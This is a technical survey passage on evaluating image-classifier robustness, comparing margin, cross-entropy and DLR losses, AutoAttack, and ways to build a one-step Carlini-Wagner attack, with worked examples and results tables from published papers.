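*CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearer descriptions of such an attack. Its method trains a small network to copy a larger one that already resists attacks, then uses the small network's predictions to improve the larger one. The paper tests the results with FGSM, PGD-20, "CW-20" and AutoAttack. CW-20 is a 20-step attack that uses the margin loss under an L∞ limit of 8/255, with steps of 2/255. PGD-20 has the same limit and step size. The paper doesn't specify a few details, such as whether the attack starts at the original image or at a random point nearby, but a reader can still tell which family of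 attack it is and reproduce it closely.

The name "CW" is harder to interpret in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper on making networks trained on distilled datasets more robust. Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. The results tables give accuracy under "CW" at L∞ limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, but the appendix describes CW as an attack that replaces the condition on the label with a surrogate loss and minimises the perturbation, which is the 2016 design. The description gives no number of steps, step size or value of c.

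For networks trained on 50 synthetic CIFAR-10 images per class from D⁴M, an earlier distillation method, accuracy under CW is 23.71% at ε = 2/255, 4.26% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 8/255. An unrestricted minimum-norm attack would bring accuracy close to zero at every ε, so the evaluation must have limited the perturbation size somehow. Either PGD with the margin loss or a minimum-norm attack with its results filtered by size afterwards would produce this pattern, but the filtered attack could be much weaker.

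Li and colleagues say they follow the protocol of *DD-RobustBench* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for distilled datasets. All 15 CW results for one earlier method, SRe²L, are identical in the two papers. At least part of the 2026 column therefore depends on whatever attack Wu and colleagues ran in 2024, and later papers can repeat the label "CW" in this way without giving the attack's settings.

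### From distances to robust accuracy, and why not back

The earlier conversion from distances to robust accuracy also works here if the minimum-norm attack measures distance in the same norm as ε. Suppose such an attack finds L∞ distances of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 on five images, in units of 1/255. Two of these distances exceed 8, so measured robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is 40%.

Now suppose that someone reports only "40% at 8/255". Three distances are then at most 8 and two are greater, which says nothing more about any of them. A second model with distances of 7, 7, 7, 9 and 9 also has 40%:

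| Model | Distances (× 1/255) | Mean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 6, 10, 20 | 8.0 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 9, 9 | 7.8 | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Model B withstands every small perturbation and fails under every large one, while model A's weakness varies from image to image. An evaluator who runs only PGD with the margin loss at 8/255 cannot tell the two models apart. The sizes of the perturbations that PGD returns do not help much either, because the margin loss does not penalize size. PGD may return an example at 8/255 for an image whose nearest adversarial example is at 1/255.

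Converting between norms is even harder. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 8/255 can have an L2 norm anywhere from 0.031, if it changes one value, to 1.74, if it changes all of them by the full amount. An adversarial example must therefore exist within the L∞ limit if the true minimum L2 distance is below 0.031, and cannot exist there if that distance is above 1.74. Between those values, one may or may not exist, so the evaluator has to run an L∞ attack. The mean L2 distance that Carlini and Wagner found for their undefended CIFAR-10 network, 0.17, falls in that range.

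### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein objected to the margin loss on one point when they designed AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. The margin depends on the scale of the logits, although the network's decisions do not. They suggested that a defence could in principle exploit this with an extreme rescaling that spoils the gradients. Their alternative is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by another gap between logits:

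DLR = −( Z_y − max{ Z_i : i ≠ y } ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

Here Z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and Z₍₃₎ the third largest. The attacker maximises this loss. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 with the first class true, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. Multiplying all three logits by 100 or adding a constant to them does not change it. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the input correctly and becomes positive when another class has the largest logit.

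A constant rescaling, however, does little harm to PGD with sign steps. Multiplying the margin by 100 multiplies its gradient by 100 but leaves the signs unchanged, so the attack takes the same path until the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to store. A scale that varies from one input to another is a more plausible problem. If moving the image shrinks the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0.5, the margin falls from 2 to 1, which looks like progress, but halving all the logits would never change the label, however many times it was repeated. The DLR loss stays at −0.67, so its gradient does not push the attack toward such a move.

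The third logit in the DLR loss also changes the direction of the search. At logits of 4, 2 and 1, the derivatives of the margin loss are −1, +1 and 0, with the loss signed so that the attacker maximises it. Those of the DLR loss are −1/9, +3/9 and −2/9. The DLR loss therefore puts the most weight on raising the runner-up, and it also increases when the third logit falls. Croce and Hein explain that the loss favours points where the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is much lower, which biases the search towards a change of label.

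For a targeted attack on class t, they use

targeted DLR = −( Z_y − Z_t ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2 )

The old denominator would fail whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. The numerator and denominator would then be equal, so the loss would be −1 for all nearby inputs, with zero gradient. The averaged denominator avoids this but requires at least four classes, and the untargeted version requires at least three. Neither could therefore replace the logit difference that Mahmood and colleagues used on their two-class ballot images.

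To compare the losses, Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. They ran several versions of PGD and APGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε. At set iterations, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. The table gives mean robust accuracy over the 43 models, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Its PGD results are for the version with momentum and steps of ε/4, the combination that most often did best.

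| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Nearly all the improvement came from replacing cross-entropy. On average, DLR was no better than the margin loss with PGD and about one point better with APGD. The reason to prefer DLR is that the margin loss did much worse on some models. On individual models it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, and an evaluator testing one model cannot know in advance whether it is one of the exceptions. For models trained against L2 perturbations, the choice of loss made little difference.

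### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks in a fixed order, and each one runs only on the images that withstood the ones before it:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, again for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that help.

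The two APGD stages alone take 1,000 gradient evaluations on an image that withstands every attack, 50 times as many as CW-20, but at most 100 on an image that the first stage breaks. The evaluator does not choose a step size or c, which rules out the kind of mistake that ruined many of the shortened Carlini-Wagner attacks. FAB and Square Attack add other kinds of search, since a defence that makes one kind miss adversarial examples may not do the same to another.

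Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

The accuracy AutoAttack reports is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, presents a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and it describes a model that scored 18.50%. Square Attack had lowered that figure by more than 10 points after the three gradient-based attacks, a sign that the model's gradients were misleading. Running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%. The leaderboard therefore accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, and it excludes some kinds of defence, including those with zero gradients or random behaviour.

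### The two attacks on the same models

*CARD* tests the same networks with PGD-20, CW-20 and AutoAttack, all at ε = 8/255. The table shows five versions of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. The last three rows are distillation methods.

| Training method | PGD-20 | CW-20 | AutoAttack | CW-20 minus AutoAttack |
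|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 51.53% | 50.57% | 48.04% | 2.53 |
| TRADES | 52.21% | 50.48% | 49.18% | 1.30 |
| PeerAiD | 53.78% | 51.64% | 49.56% | 2.08 |
| AdaAD+IGDM | 57.01% | 53.83% | 52.75% | 1.08 |
| CARD, added to AdaAD+IGDM | 57.03% | 54.37% | 52.92% | 1.45 |

Across the 12 versions of ResNet-18 in this test, PGD-20 overestimated robust accuracy by an average of 3.8 points relative to AutoAttack, and CW-20 by 1.6 points. Changing only the loss therefore reduced the overestimate by more than half, without extra computation. An error of one or two points may be acceptable for a quick check during development.

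It is less acceptable for ranking methods whose scores differ by about the same amount. PGD adversarial training scores slightly higher than TRADES under CW-20, but TRADES scores more than a point higher under AutoAttack. CARD's gain over AdaAD+IGDM is 0.54 points under CW-20 but 0.17 under AutoAttack, or 17 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gain was smaller under CW-20 (0.67 points) than under AutoAttack (0.83 points).

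The margin loss no longer had an advantage over cross-entropy when the attacker had no access to the tested network. Li and colleagues computed adversarial examples on other robust networks, using 100 steps, and tried them on 12 versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In 25 of 36 comparisons, accuracy was slightly higher on examples made with the margin loss than on those made with cross-entropy, so the margin-loss examples transferred slightly less well.

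The gap to AutoAttack can also be much larger than two points. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, the CW and AutoAttack results at 2/255 differ by 0.5 to 1.9 points for the D⁴M networks on CIFAR-10. For networks trained with ROME, a distillation method meant to improve robustness, the difference reaches 9.1 points: with ten synthetic images per class, accuracy is 25.22% under CW and 16.10% under AutoAttack. D⁴M's accuracy is 20.16% under CW and 18.51% under AutoAttack, so ROME is about five points ahead under CW but more than two points behind under AutoAttack.

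Part of this gap may come from the unclear CW settings rather than the margin loss. The AutoAttack label is also unclear, because the paper describes a fixed ensemble like Croce and Hein's but cites a 2022 paper on a different method, adaptive auto attack. On these figures, a reader who saw only the CW column would pick the wrong method as more robust.

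## How a one-step Carlini-Wagner attack is built

CW-20 computes 20 gradients per image, while a one-step attack computes only one, at the original image, and moves the image once. Using only one step also changes what the L2 attack optimises, because the distance term has no effect on the first step.

While the margin u is positive, the objective and its gradient are

J(δ) = ‖δ‖₂² + c·u(x + δ)

∇J(δ) = 2δ − c·g

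where g = −∇u is the direction in which the margin falls fastest. At the original image δ is zero, so only −c·g remains. The squared distance is flat at that point. Changing one pixel by 0.001 adds just 0.000001 to it, while the margin changes in proportion to the move.

In the two-pixel linear example, the margin starts at 4 and g is (3, 4). With c = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent changes the image by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5. The distance term then has a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), and descent on this term moves the image back toward the original, so the second step covers only 0.4. A one-step attack stops before the distance term begins to counteract the push toward misclassification.

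The constant c therefore changes only the length of the first step. Carlini and Wagner point out that with c = 0 gradient descent never leaves the original image, and that with a large c the first steps are taken without regard to distance. In a one-step attack, the latter is true for every positive c. Searching over c would only try different step lengths in the same direction, so an attacker may as well choose the length directly.

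All this depends on squaring the norm. With the plain norm, the image in the linear example does not move for any c below 0.2. The L∞ version of the attack, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also covers, penalises only the part of each pixel's change above a threshold τ. That penalty also has zero gradient at the original image, so the first step again depends only on the margin.

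Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* that one-step attacks generally put more weight on misclassification and less on keeping the perturbation small. They add that these attacks often change the image more than necessary, because it is hard to know in advance how large a step is needed. In the one-step Carlini-Wagner attack, the weight on distance is zero, and only the chosen step length keeps the perturbation small.

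### Four ways to take the step

An attacker who has g can turn it into a change of the image in at least four reasonable ways, each of which could be called a one-step Carlini-Wagner attack. In the table, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g, and η is the learning rate of the Adam optimiser. The last column gives the estimated fall in the margin, assuming the margin is linear near x.

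| Construction | New image | Setting | Estimated fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 step | x + ε · g/‖g‖₂ | ε | ε · ‖g‖₂ |
| Sign step | x + ε · sign(g) | ε | ε · ‖g‖₁ |
| Linearised step | x + u · g/‖g‖₂² | none | u |
| Adam step | (tanh(w + η · sign(g)) + 1)/2 | η | η · Σ 2xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)·abs(gᵢ) |

The first three also need clipping to keep the pixels between 0 and 1, which can make the step shorter and weaker than the estimate. On an MNIST digit, for example, a black pixel cannot get darker, so clipping cancels the move at every black pixel where g is negative.

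The L2 step and the sign step are fixed-budget attacks. If the margin is linear, each is the best possible single move in its own norm. In the linear example, the L2 step reaches the boundary at ε = 0.8, at the point (0.48, 0.64). The sign step reaches it at ε = 4/7, changing both pixels by about 0.57. Its largest pixel change is smaller than the L2 step's 0.64, and its L2 length of 0.81 is only slightly greater than the L2 step's 0.8.

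With more pixels the two can differ much more. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, note that the angle between a gradient and its sign can approach 90 degrees in high dimensions. (The surname has nothing to do with the Adam optimiser.) The cosine of this angle is

‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

for an image with n values. It is 0.99 in the linear example and about 0.8 if the values of g follow a bell curve around zero. If the gradient of a 784-pixel digit is concentrated in a single pixel, it is only 1/28. The sign step then moves 783 pixels that have no effect on the margin, and for the same L2 length it lowers the margin by 1/28 as much as the L2 step. Ozbulak and colleagues make the same objection to sign steps, which keep each pixel's direction but discard how much each pixel matters.

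The linearised step doesn't need an ε, because it computes how far away the boundary would be if the margin were linear. When the model has two classes, it is the same as the first step of DeepFool. In the linear example, the step lands exactly on the boundary, where the two logits are equal, so an implementation has to multiply it by slightly more than 1 to change the label.

The step's length, u/‖g‖, estimates the distance to the boundary. It gives an upper bound only if the evaluator runs the model on the moved image and finds that the label has changed. Computing u/‖g‖ for a whole test set without this check does not count as running an attack.

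An attacker can also get a distance from an L2 or sign step by searching over the step's length. *Foolbox* (2017), which introduced the attack library of that name, describes two attacks that compute one gradient and then search for the smallest ε that works, one along the gradient and the other along its sign. Each trial length takes a forward pass but no new gradient. With the margin as the loss, these would be one-step Carlini-Wagner attacks with a search over the length. A search over c can achieve no more than that here.

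### One Adam step in tanh space

The Adam step is the most literal way to shorten the original algorithm, since it keeps both the tanh substitution and the optimiser. For each variable, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, both starting at zero. If the first gradient is h, the usual settings give m = 0.1h and v = 0.001h². Adam then divides m by 0.1 and v by 0.001 to correct for the start at zero, which leaves h and h². The first step is therefore

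−η · h/(√(h²) + 10⁻⁸) ≈ −η · sign(h)

Every variable with a gradient well above 10⁻⁸ in size moves by almost exactly η, because the constant c cancels. The value of c matters only for variables with extremely small gradients. A variable with a gradient of size 10⁻⁸ moves by only half of η, and raising c tenfold would bring its step close to η.

The attack takes this step in w, so the change in the pixel depends on the slope of the tanh substitution. From x = (tanh(w) + 1)/2,

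dx/dw = (1 − tanh²(w))/2 = 2x(1 − x)

The slope is positive, so the pixel moves in the direction of sign(g) by about 2x(1 − x)·η. The table gives the move at the reference learning rate of 0.01, first on the scale from 0 to 1 and then in the 255 brightness levels of a stored image.

| Original brightness | Change in brightness | In levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.0038 | 0.96 |
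| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| 0 (black) | 0.000000005 | 0.000001 |

Black and white pixels move very little, and they move at all only because the reference script shrinks pixel values slightly. When the attacker rounds the image to whole levels, pixels darker than about 0.11 or brighter than about 0.89 return to their original values, and all the others change by exactly one level. At this learning rate, the attack is therefore a sign step of 1/255 that leaves the darkest and brightest pixels unchanged.

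A larger learning rate does not solve the problem on MNIST, where most pixels are black. Raising a black pixel to a brightness of 0.1 in one step requires a learning rate of about 6.5, and the same step would turn every mid-grey pixel almost completely black or white. Plain gradient descent in w would be worse, because the factor 2x(1 − x) would then apply twice, once when computing the gradient and once when converting the step back to pixels.

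Setting the number of steps to 1 in the reference script does not produce this attack either. At each step, Carlini's code tests the image it used to compute the gradient, before the update to w takes effect. With one step per value of c, it therefore tests only the unmodified image, nine times. The attack would fail on every correctly classified image, and the model would look perfectly robust.

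With two steps, the script tests the image after Adam's first move. It repeats this test for nine values of c, but the images are practically the same because c cancels out of that move. With early stopping on, any setting below ten steps makes the program divide by zero, because it checks progress after every tenth of the permitted steps and rounds that tenth down to zero.

### Margin and cross-entropy directions

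FGSM is a sign step on cross-entropy, so the sign step on the margin differs from it only in the loss. Let k be the strongest class other than the true class y. The two losses give these directions:

margin: g = ∇(Z_k − Z_y)

cross-entropy: ∇L = Σ pᵢ · ∇(Zᵢ − Z_y), summed over every class i other than y

The margin direction raises the score of one rival class relative to the true class, while the cross-entropy direction raises every rival's score in proportion to that rival's probability.

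With two classes there is only one rival, so ∇L = p_k · g and the two gradients point in the same direction. A sign step, an L2 step or an Adam step then gives the same image for either loss, apart from rounding and Adam's small constant. A one-step Carlini-Wagner attack with a sign step is therefore the same as FGSM on a two-class model.

With three classes the directions can differ. Take logits of 4, 2 and 1 with the first class true. The two rivals have probabilities of 0.11 and 0.04, so they account for 73% and 27% of the cross-entropy mixture. Suppose that in a two-pixel image their gradients against the true class are (3, 4) and (4, −12). The margin direction is (3, 4), while the cross-entropy direction is proportional to

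0.73 × (3, 4) + 0.27 × (4, −12) ≈ (3.3, −0.3)

The second pixel has the opposite sign, so the two attacks move it in opposite directions. With ε = 0.2, the sign step on the margin reduces the gap of 2 to the second class by only 1.4, so it fails. The sign step on cross-entropy reduces the gap of 3 to the third class by 3.2, so it succeeds.

The margin loss does worse here because the runner-up is not the class with the nearest boundary. In L2 distance, the boundary with the second class is 2/5 = 0.4 away and the boundary with the third is 3/12.6 = 0.24 away. DeepFool compares these distances and would step toward the third class. This comparison requires a separate gradient for each rival class, which takes more computation than one gradient evaluation when there are many classes. An iterative attack on the margin can switch to another class if it overtakes the runner-up, but a one-step attack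 cannot.

In a targeted attack on a confidently classified image, the first steps with the cross-entropy and margin losses are nearly identical, because the cross-entropy gradient that Ozbulak and colleagues derived for this case is also the margin gradient. When the network is unsure, the cross-entropy gradient mixes gradients from several classes, so the two steps can differ.

In an untargeted attack on a very confident network, the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes, as with the earlier logits of 40, 20 and 10. Its direction is still almost the same as the margin direction, because nearly all the weight in the mixture falls on the second class. In exact arithmetic, taking the gradient's sign or dividing it by its length would therefore make up for its small size. The Adam step would still shrink, because gradients this small fall below Adam's constant of 10⁻⁸.

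Rounding can also change the gradient's direction. The full gradient at these logits is roughly p_k∇Z_k − (1 − p_y)∇Z_y, where the two weights are almost equal. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the two logits exceeds about 17, which removes the second term. The much smaller p_k doesn't round to 0 until the gap reaches about 100. Between those two values, the usual implementation of cross-entropy follows ∇Z_k alone, which raises the rival's logit regardless of the effect on the true class's logit.

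This can make a step counterproductive. Suppose that ∇Z_k is (5, −1) and ∇Z_y is (2, −5), so their difference is again (3, 4). The correct sign step raises both pixels and lowers the margin by 7ε. After rounding, the cross-entropy step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which increases the margin by ε. Above a gap of about 100, the computed gradient is zero and the image stays unchanged, as happened with the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues tested. Using the margin gradient avoids both the wrong step direction and the zero gradient.

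### Images the model already misclassifies

An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has a negative margin. The way the programmer wrote the loss determines whether a one-step attack correctly leaves such an image unchanged.

With κ = 0, the original loss max(u, 0) is flat when u is negative, so its gradient is zero. A sign step or an Adam step then leaves the image unchanged. The L2 step divides the zero gradient by its zero norm and may return an image of invalid values.

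Fixed-budget attacks often leave out the floor. For example, *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) defines the PGD loss as the largest other logit minus the true class's logit, with no limit. An L2 or sign step on this loss usually pushes a misclassified image further into the wrong class, which is normally harmless. But if the margin is curved, a long step could bring the image back across the boundary.

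The linearised step is riskier when the model already misclassifies the image. If u is −1 and g is (3, 4), the formula u · g/‖g‖² gives a step of length 0.2 in the direction of −g, back towards the true class. If the implementation also multiplies the step by 1.02 to ensure it crosses the boundary, the image ends up on the correct side. The attack would then correct errors the model makes without any attack, and measured robust accuracy could exceed clean accuracy. Running a forward pass before the attack prevents this, since the evaluator can count the misclassified images as errors and leave them unchanged.

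### What curvature does to a single step

One step is exact in the linear example, but a network's margin can bend between the original image and the boundary. Suppose that at distance r along g the margin is

u(r) = 4 − 5r + r²

At the original image, the margin is 4 and falls at a rate of 5, as in the linear example, so the linearised step again has length 4/5 = 0.8. But the margin falls more slowly along the step, so it is still 0.64 at the end and the image keeps its original label.

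A second step uses the slope at the new point, which is −5 + 2 × 0.8 = −3.4. It adds 0.64/3.4 = 0.188 and reaches a distance of 0.988, where the margin is 0.035. A third step brings the distance to 0.99995. The true boundary is at r = 1, so the second gradient removes most of the error left by the first. A one-step attack does not compute a second gradient, so it cannot make this correction. A fixed L2 step of 0.9 also fails, because the margin there is 0.31, while the linear estimate is −0.5.

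The same starting margin and slope can belong to very different curves:

| Margin at distance r | Boundary | Margin after a linearised step of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 − 5r | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 − 5r + r² | 1 | 0.64 |
| 4 − 5r − r² | 0.70 | −0.64 |
| 4 − 5r + 2r² | none | 1.28 |

On the third curve, the step succeeds but goes 14% further than necessary. A search over the step length, as in the Foolbox attacks, would find the boundary on each of the first three curves without computing another gradient. The search would fail on the fourth curve because the margin never falls below 0.875 in this direction. An adversarial example may still exist in another direction, but finding it requires a new gradient or a different starting point.

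Training a classifier on one-step adversarial examples can make this curvature worse. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbations from a single-step and a multi-step attack on ImageNet classifiers. The average was 0.13 for an ordinary classifier and 0.02 for one of the same design trained on one-step adversarial examples, so the first gradient on the latter gave almost no indication of where a longer search would go.

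Small gradients were not the reason, since the average gradient was larger on the trained classifier, at 0.17 against 0.10. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss and found that it curved sharply close to the image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss farther away. Their tests used cross-entropy, but the margin is computed from the same logits, so replacing cross-entropy with the margin would not necessarily remove the problem.

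Their remedy is to move the image at random before computing the gradient. With the margin direction in place of the cross-entropy gradient, their attack, R+FGSM, becomes

x₀ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x′ = x₀ + (ε − α) · sign(g(x₀))

The noise comes from a normal distribution, and α is smaller than ε. Tramèr and colleagues used α = ε/2, so each pixel moves by ε if the random and gradient steps go in the same direction and returns to its original value otherwise. If the margin were linear, the random step would not change it on average, and the attack would lower the margin by half as much as an ordinary sign step. But the attack did better than a step from the original image on all five ImageNet classifiers they tested, so the margin cannot have been close to linear there.

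After a random start, the perturbation at x₀ is no longer zero, so the distance term affects the step, and an attacker who keeps the full Carlini-Wagner objective has to choose c again. Suppose the random move in the linear example is (0.1, −0.1). The descent direction is then c·g − 2δ = (3c − 0.2, 4c + 0.2). For any c below 0.067, the first pixel moves back towards its original value, even though raising it would lower the margin. R+FGSM avoids this by leaving out the distance term and using ε to limit the change.

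### Documented versions

There does not seem to be a standard method called the "one-step Carlini-Wagner attack". The documented versions combine a sign step with the margin loss from the 2016 attack. They drop that attack's L2 distance, tanh substitution and Adam optimizer.

The plainest example comes from the public attack competition that Mądry and colleagues ran on a robust MNIST network in 2017. Entrants could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The competition page's leaderboard, in *mnist challenge* (2017), lists several entries as "FGSM on the CW loss", next to others that use FGSM on cross-entropy. The companion page for CIFAR-10, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), uses the same label.

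The competition's attack code has settings for the loss ("xent" for cross-entropy, "cw" for the margin loss), the number of steps, the step size and the random start. One step of 0.3 with no random start gives exactly the sign construction. The MNIST leaderboard lists the number of steps and restarts for some PGD entries, but it lists no settings for the FGSM entries and does not include a reason for the choice of loss. Many entries came from the organisers, who presumably wanted a simple baseline for each combination of loss and attack.

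Some of the entries are transfer attacks, including one from Tramèr that took the gradient from a network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. In a transfer attack, even the linearised step no longer applies to the network under attack, because u and g describe the substitute network's boundary.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, give a reason for using the margin loss. Their method, SEAT, trains a network on one-step adversarial examples, which takes much less computation than training on PGD examples. They argue that one-step training depends heavily on the initial gradient direction, and that the margin loss is known to help in this situation. The argument is sensible, since PGD, unlike a single step, can correct a poor first direction. It would not apply to a two-class problem, where both losses give the same direction.

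SEAT starts at a random point x + δ within the limit ε and takes one sign step on the margin loss plus an extra term:

λ · abs( ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) ), with λ = 0.5

Here ℓ is the loss. The extra term measures how much the loss at the random point differs from its linear prediction, so the attack favors images where the network is close to an error and strongly curved. Training then reduces this curvature. Li and Yu report that the margin loss and the extra term together produced stronger attacks and more robust networks.

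If the extra term also uses the margin loss, its effect on the step is easy to work out. Where the loss is higher than the linear prediction, the attack takes the sign of

1.5 · g(x + δ) − 0.5 · g(x)

This exaggerates the change in direction between the original image and the random point. Where the loss is lower than predicted, the attack uses the average of the two directions instead. Both cases need a gradient at two points, so SEAT's attack takes one step but computes two gradients. An evaluator who used it as a one-step attack would be using more information than FGSM does.

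An attacker who sees only the model's probabilities can build the step as well, by estimating g. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes a method based on the fact that the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits minus a shared constant. The constant cancels in a difference, so log p_y − log p_k is exactly the margin. The attacker raises and lowers each pixel slightly and records how the margin responds:

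gᵢ ≈ −( u(x + h·eᵢ) − u(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ changes only pixel i and h is a small number. This takes two queries per pixel value, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the result can go into any of the four constructions. Tramèr and colleagues suggest combining such an estimate with R+FGSM. With so many queries per gradient, taking only one step saves far more than it does for an attacker with full access. The estimate fails, however, if the model is so confident that it reports a probability of exactly 0 for every other class, because the logarithm of 0 does not exist.

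## How strong a one-step attack is, and what its results show

In their 2016 comparison, Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM under a generous rule. For each image and target class, they computed one gradient and searched for the smallest ε at which the sign step produced the target. An attack counted as a failure only if no ε worked. Iterative gradient sign, the forerunner of PGD, followed the same rule but computed a new gradient after every step of 1/256. The table gives the success rate and the mean L∞ distance of the successful attacks. The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack succeeded on every image, so its column lists only the distance.

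| Dataset and target | FGSM | Iterative gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 100%, 0.22 | 100%, 0.14 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, random | 42%, 0.26 | 100%, 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0% | 100%, 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 99%, 0.015 | 100%, 0.0078 | 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 51%, 0.029 | 100%, 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 1%, 0.34 | 100%, 0.023 | 0.019 |
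| ImageNet, untargeted | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 2%, 0.064 | 99%, 0.01 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 0% | 98%, 0.03 | 0.01 |

FGSM almost always succeeded when any wrong class counted as a success. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it needed an ε about 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack did. It also took nine gradients per image, because Carlini and Wagner attacked each of the nine wrong classes and kept the easiest. On ImageNet, FGSM needed a distance of only 0.004. This is one brightness level, the smallest change a stored image allows, so no attack could have done better.

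With a random target, FGSM failed on about half the images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on 98% of those from ImageNet. The search covered every step length, so step length can't explain these failures. Changing ε only moves the image along one path, and for 58% of the MNIST images that path never reached the target class. Iterative gradient sign used the same loss and norm but succeeded at least 98% of the time, because it computed a new gradient at each step.

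These results come from sign steps on cross-entropy, so they are indirect evidence about a one-step margin attack. But for a targeted attack on a confidently classified image, the two losses give nearly the same first step, so a sign step on the margin would probably have failed on most of the same images.

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) compared the two losses directly in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* by attacking a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. The margin loss produced the stronger attack with both 10 and 100 steps. An attack can correct a poor start even within ten steps, so this doesn't settle which loss is better for a single step. They also found that a margin between probabilities worked better than one between logits, the reverse of the 2016 result. Tiny gradients had weakened the probability-based losses in 2016,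 but sign steps discard the gradient's size, which makes the reversal less surprising.

### Accuracy under one step at a fixed limit

Sriramanan and colleagues also tested several versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used FGSM and AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. In the table, "FGSM, random start" means training on Tramèr's R+FGSM examples. FBF ("Fast is better than free") also trains on one-step examples with a random start, but adds smaller steps and early stopping. GAT is Sriramanan and colleagues' own one-step method.

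| Training method | No attack | FGSM | AutoAttack | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.30% | 15.98% | 0.00% | 0.108 |
| FGSM | 92.89% | 96.94% | 0.00% | 0.078 |
| FGSM, random start | 89.24% | 49.94% | 33.16% | 0.634 |
| FBF | 82.83% | 54.09% | 43.12% | 0.685 |
| GAT | 80.49% | 57.37% | 47.30% | 0.762 |
| PGD | 82.67% | 54.60% | 44.57% | 0.697 |
| TRADES | 81.73% | 57.39% | 48.75% | 0.743 |

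On the last five networks, FGSM overestimates robust accuracy by 9 to 17 points relative to AutoAttack. In the CARD tests described earlier, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in a 20-step attack reduced the overestimate by only about two points. Those tests used different networks, but a better loss seems unlikely to make up for taking only one step.

The network trained on plain FGSM examples has the highest accuracy of the seven under FGSM, 96.94%, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. The L2 attack needs an even smaller perturbation on this network than on the undefended one, so the network ranks last under that attack.

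### The unexplained failure on distilled networks

An attacker can restore the gradients of a defensively distilled network by dividing its logits by the temperature T, but FGSM still fails on the network, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack reached random targets at a mean distance of 0.18 on the distilled network and 0.16 on the ordinary one. Adversarial examples were almost as close on the distilled network, so distance is not a good explanation. The size of the restored gradient cannot matter either, because a sign step does not depend on it. That leaves the gradient's direction, since the margin may bend between the image and the boundary in a way that one gradient cannot capture. Nobody tested this in the 2016 experiments.

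If the network was still confident after the division by T, the margin loss would have given nearly the same step and probably the same failure. A one-step attack can therefore miss nearby adversarial examples even when it has a usable gradient.

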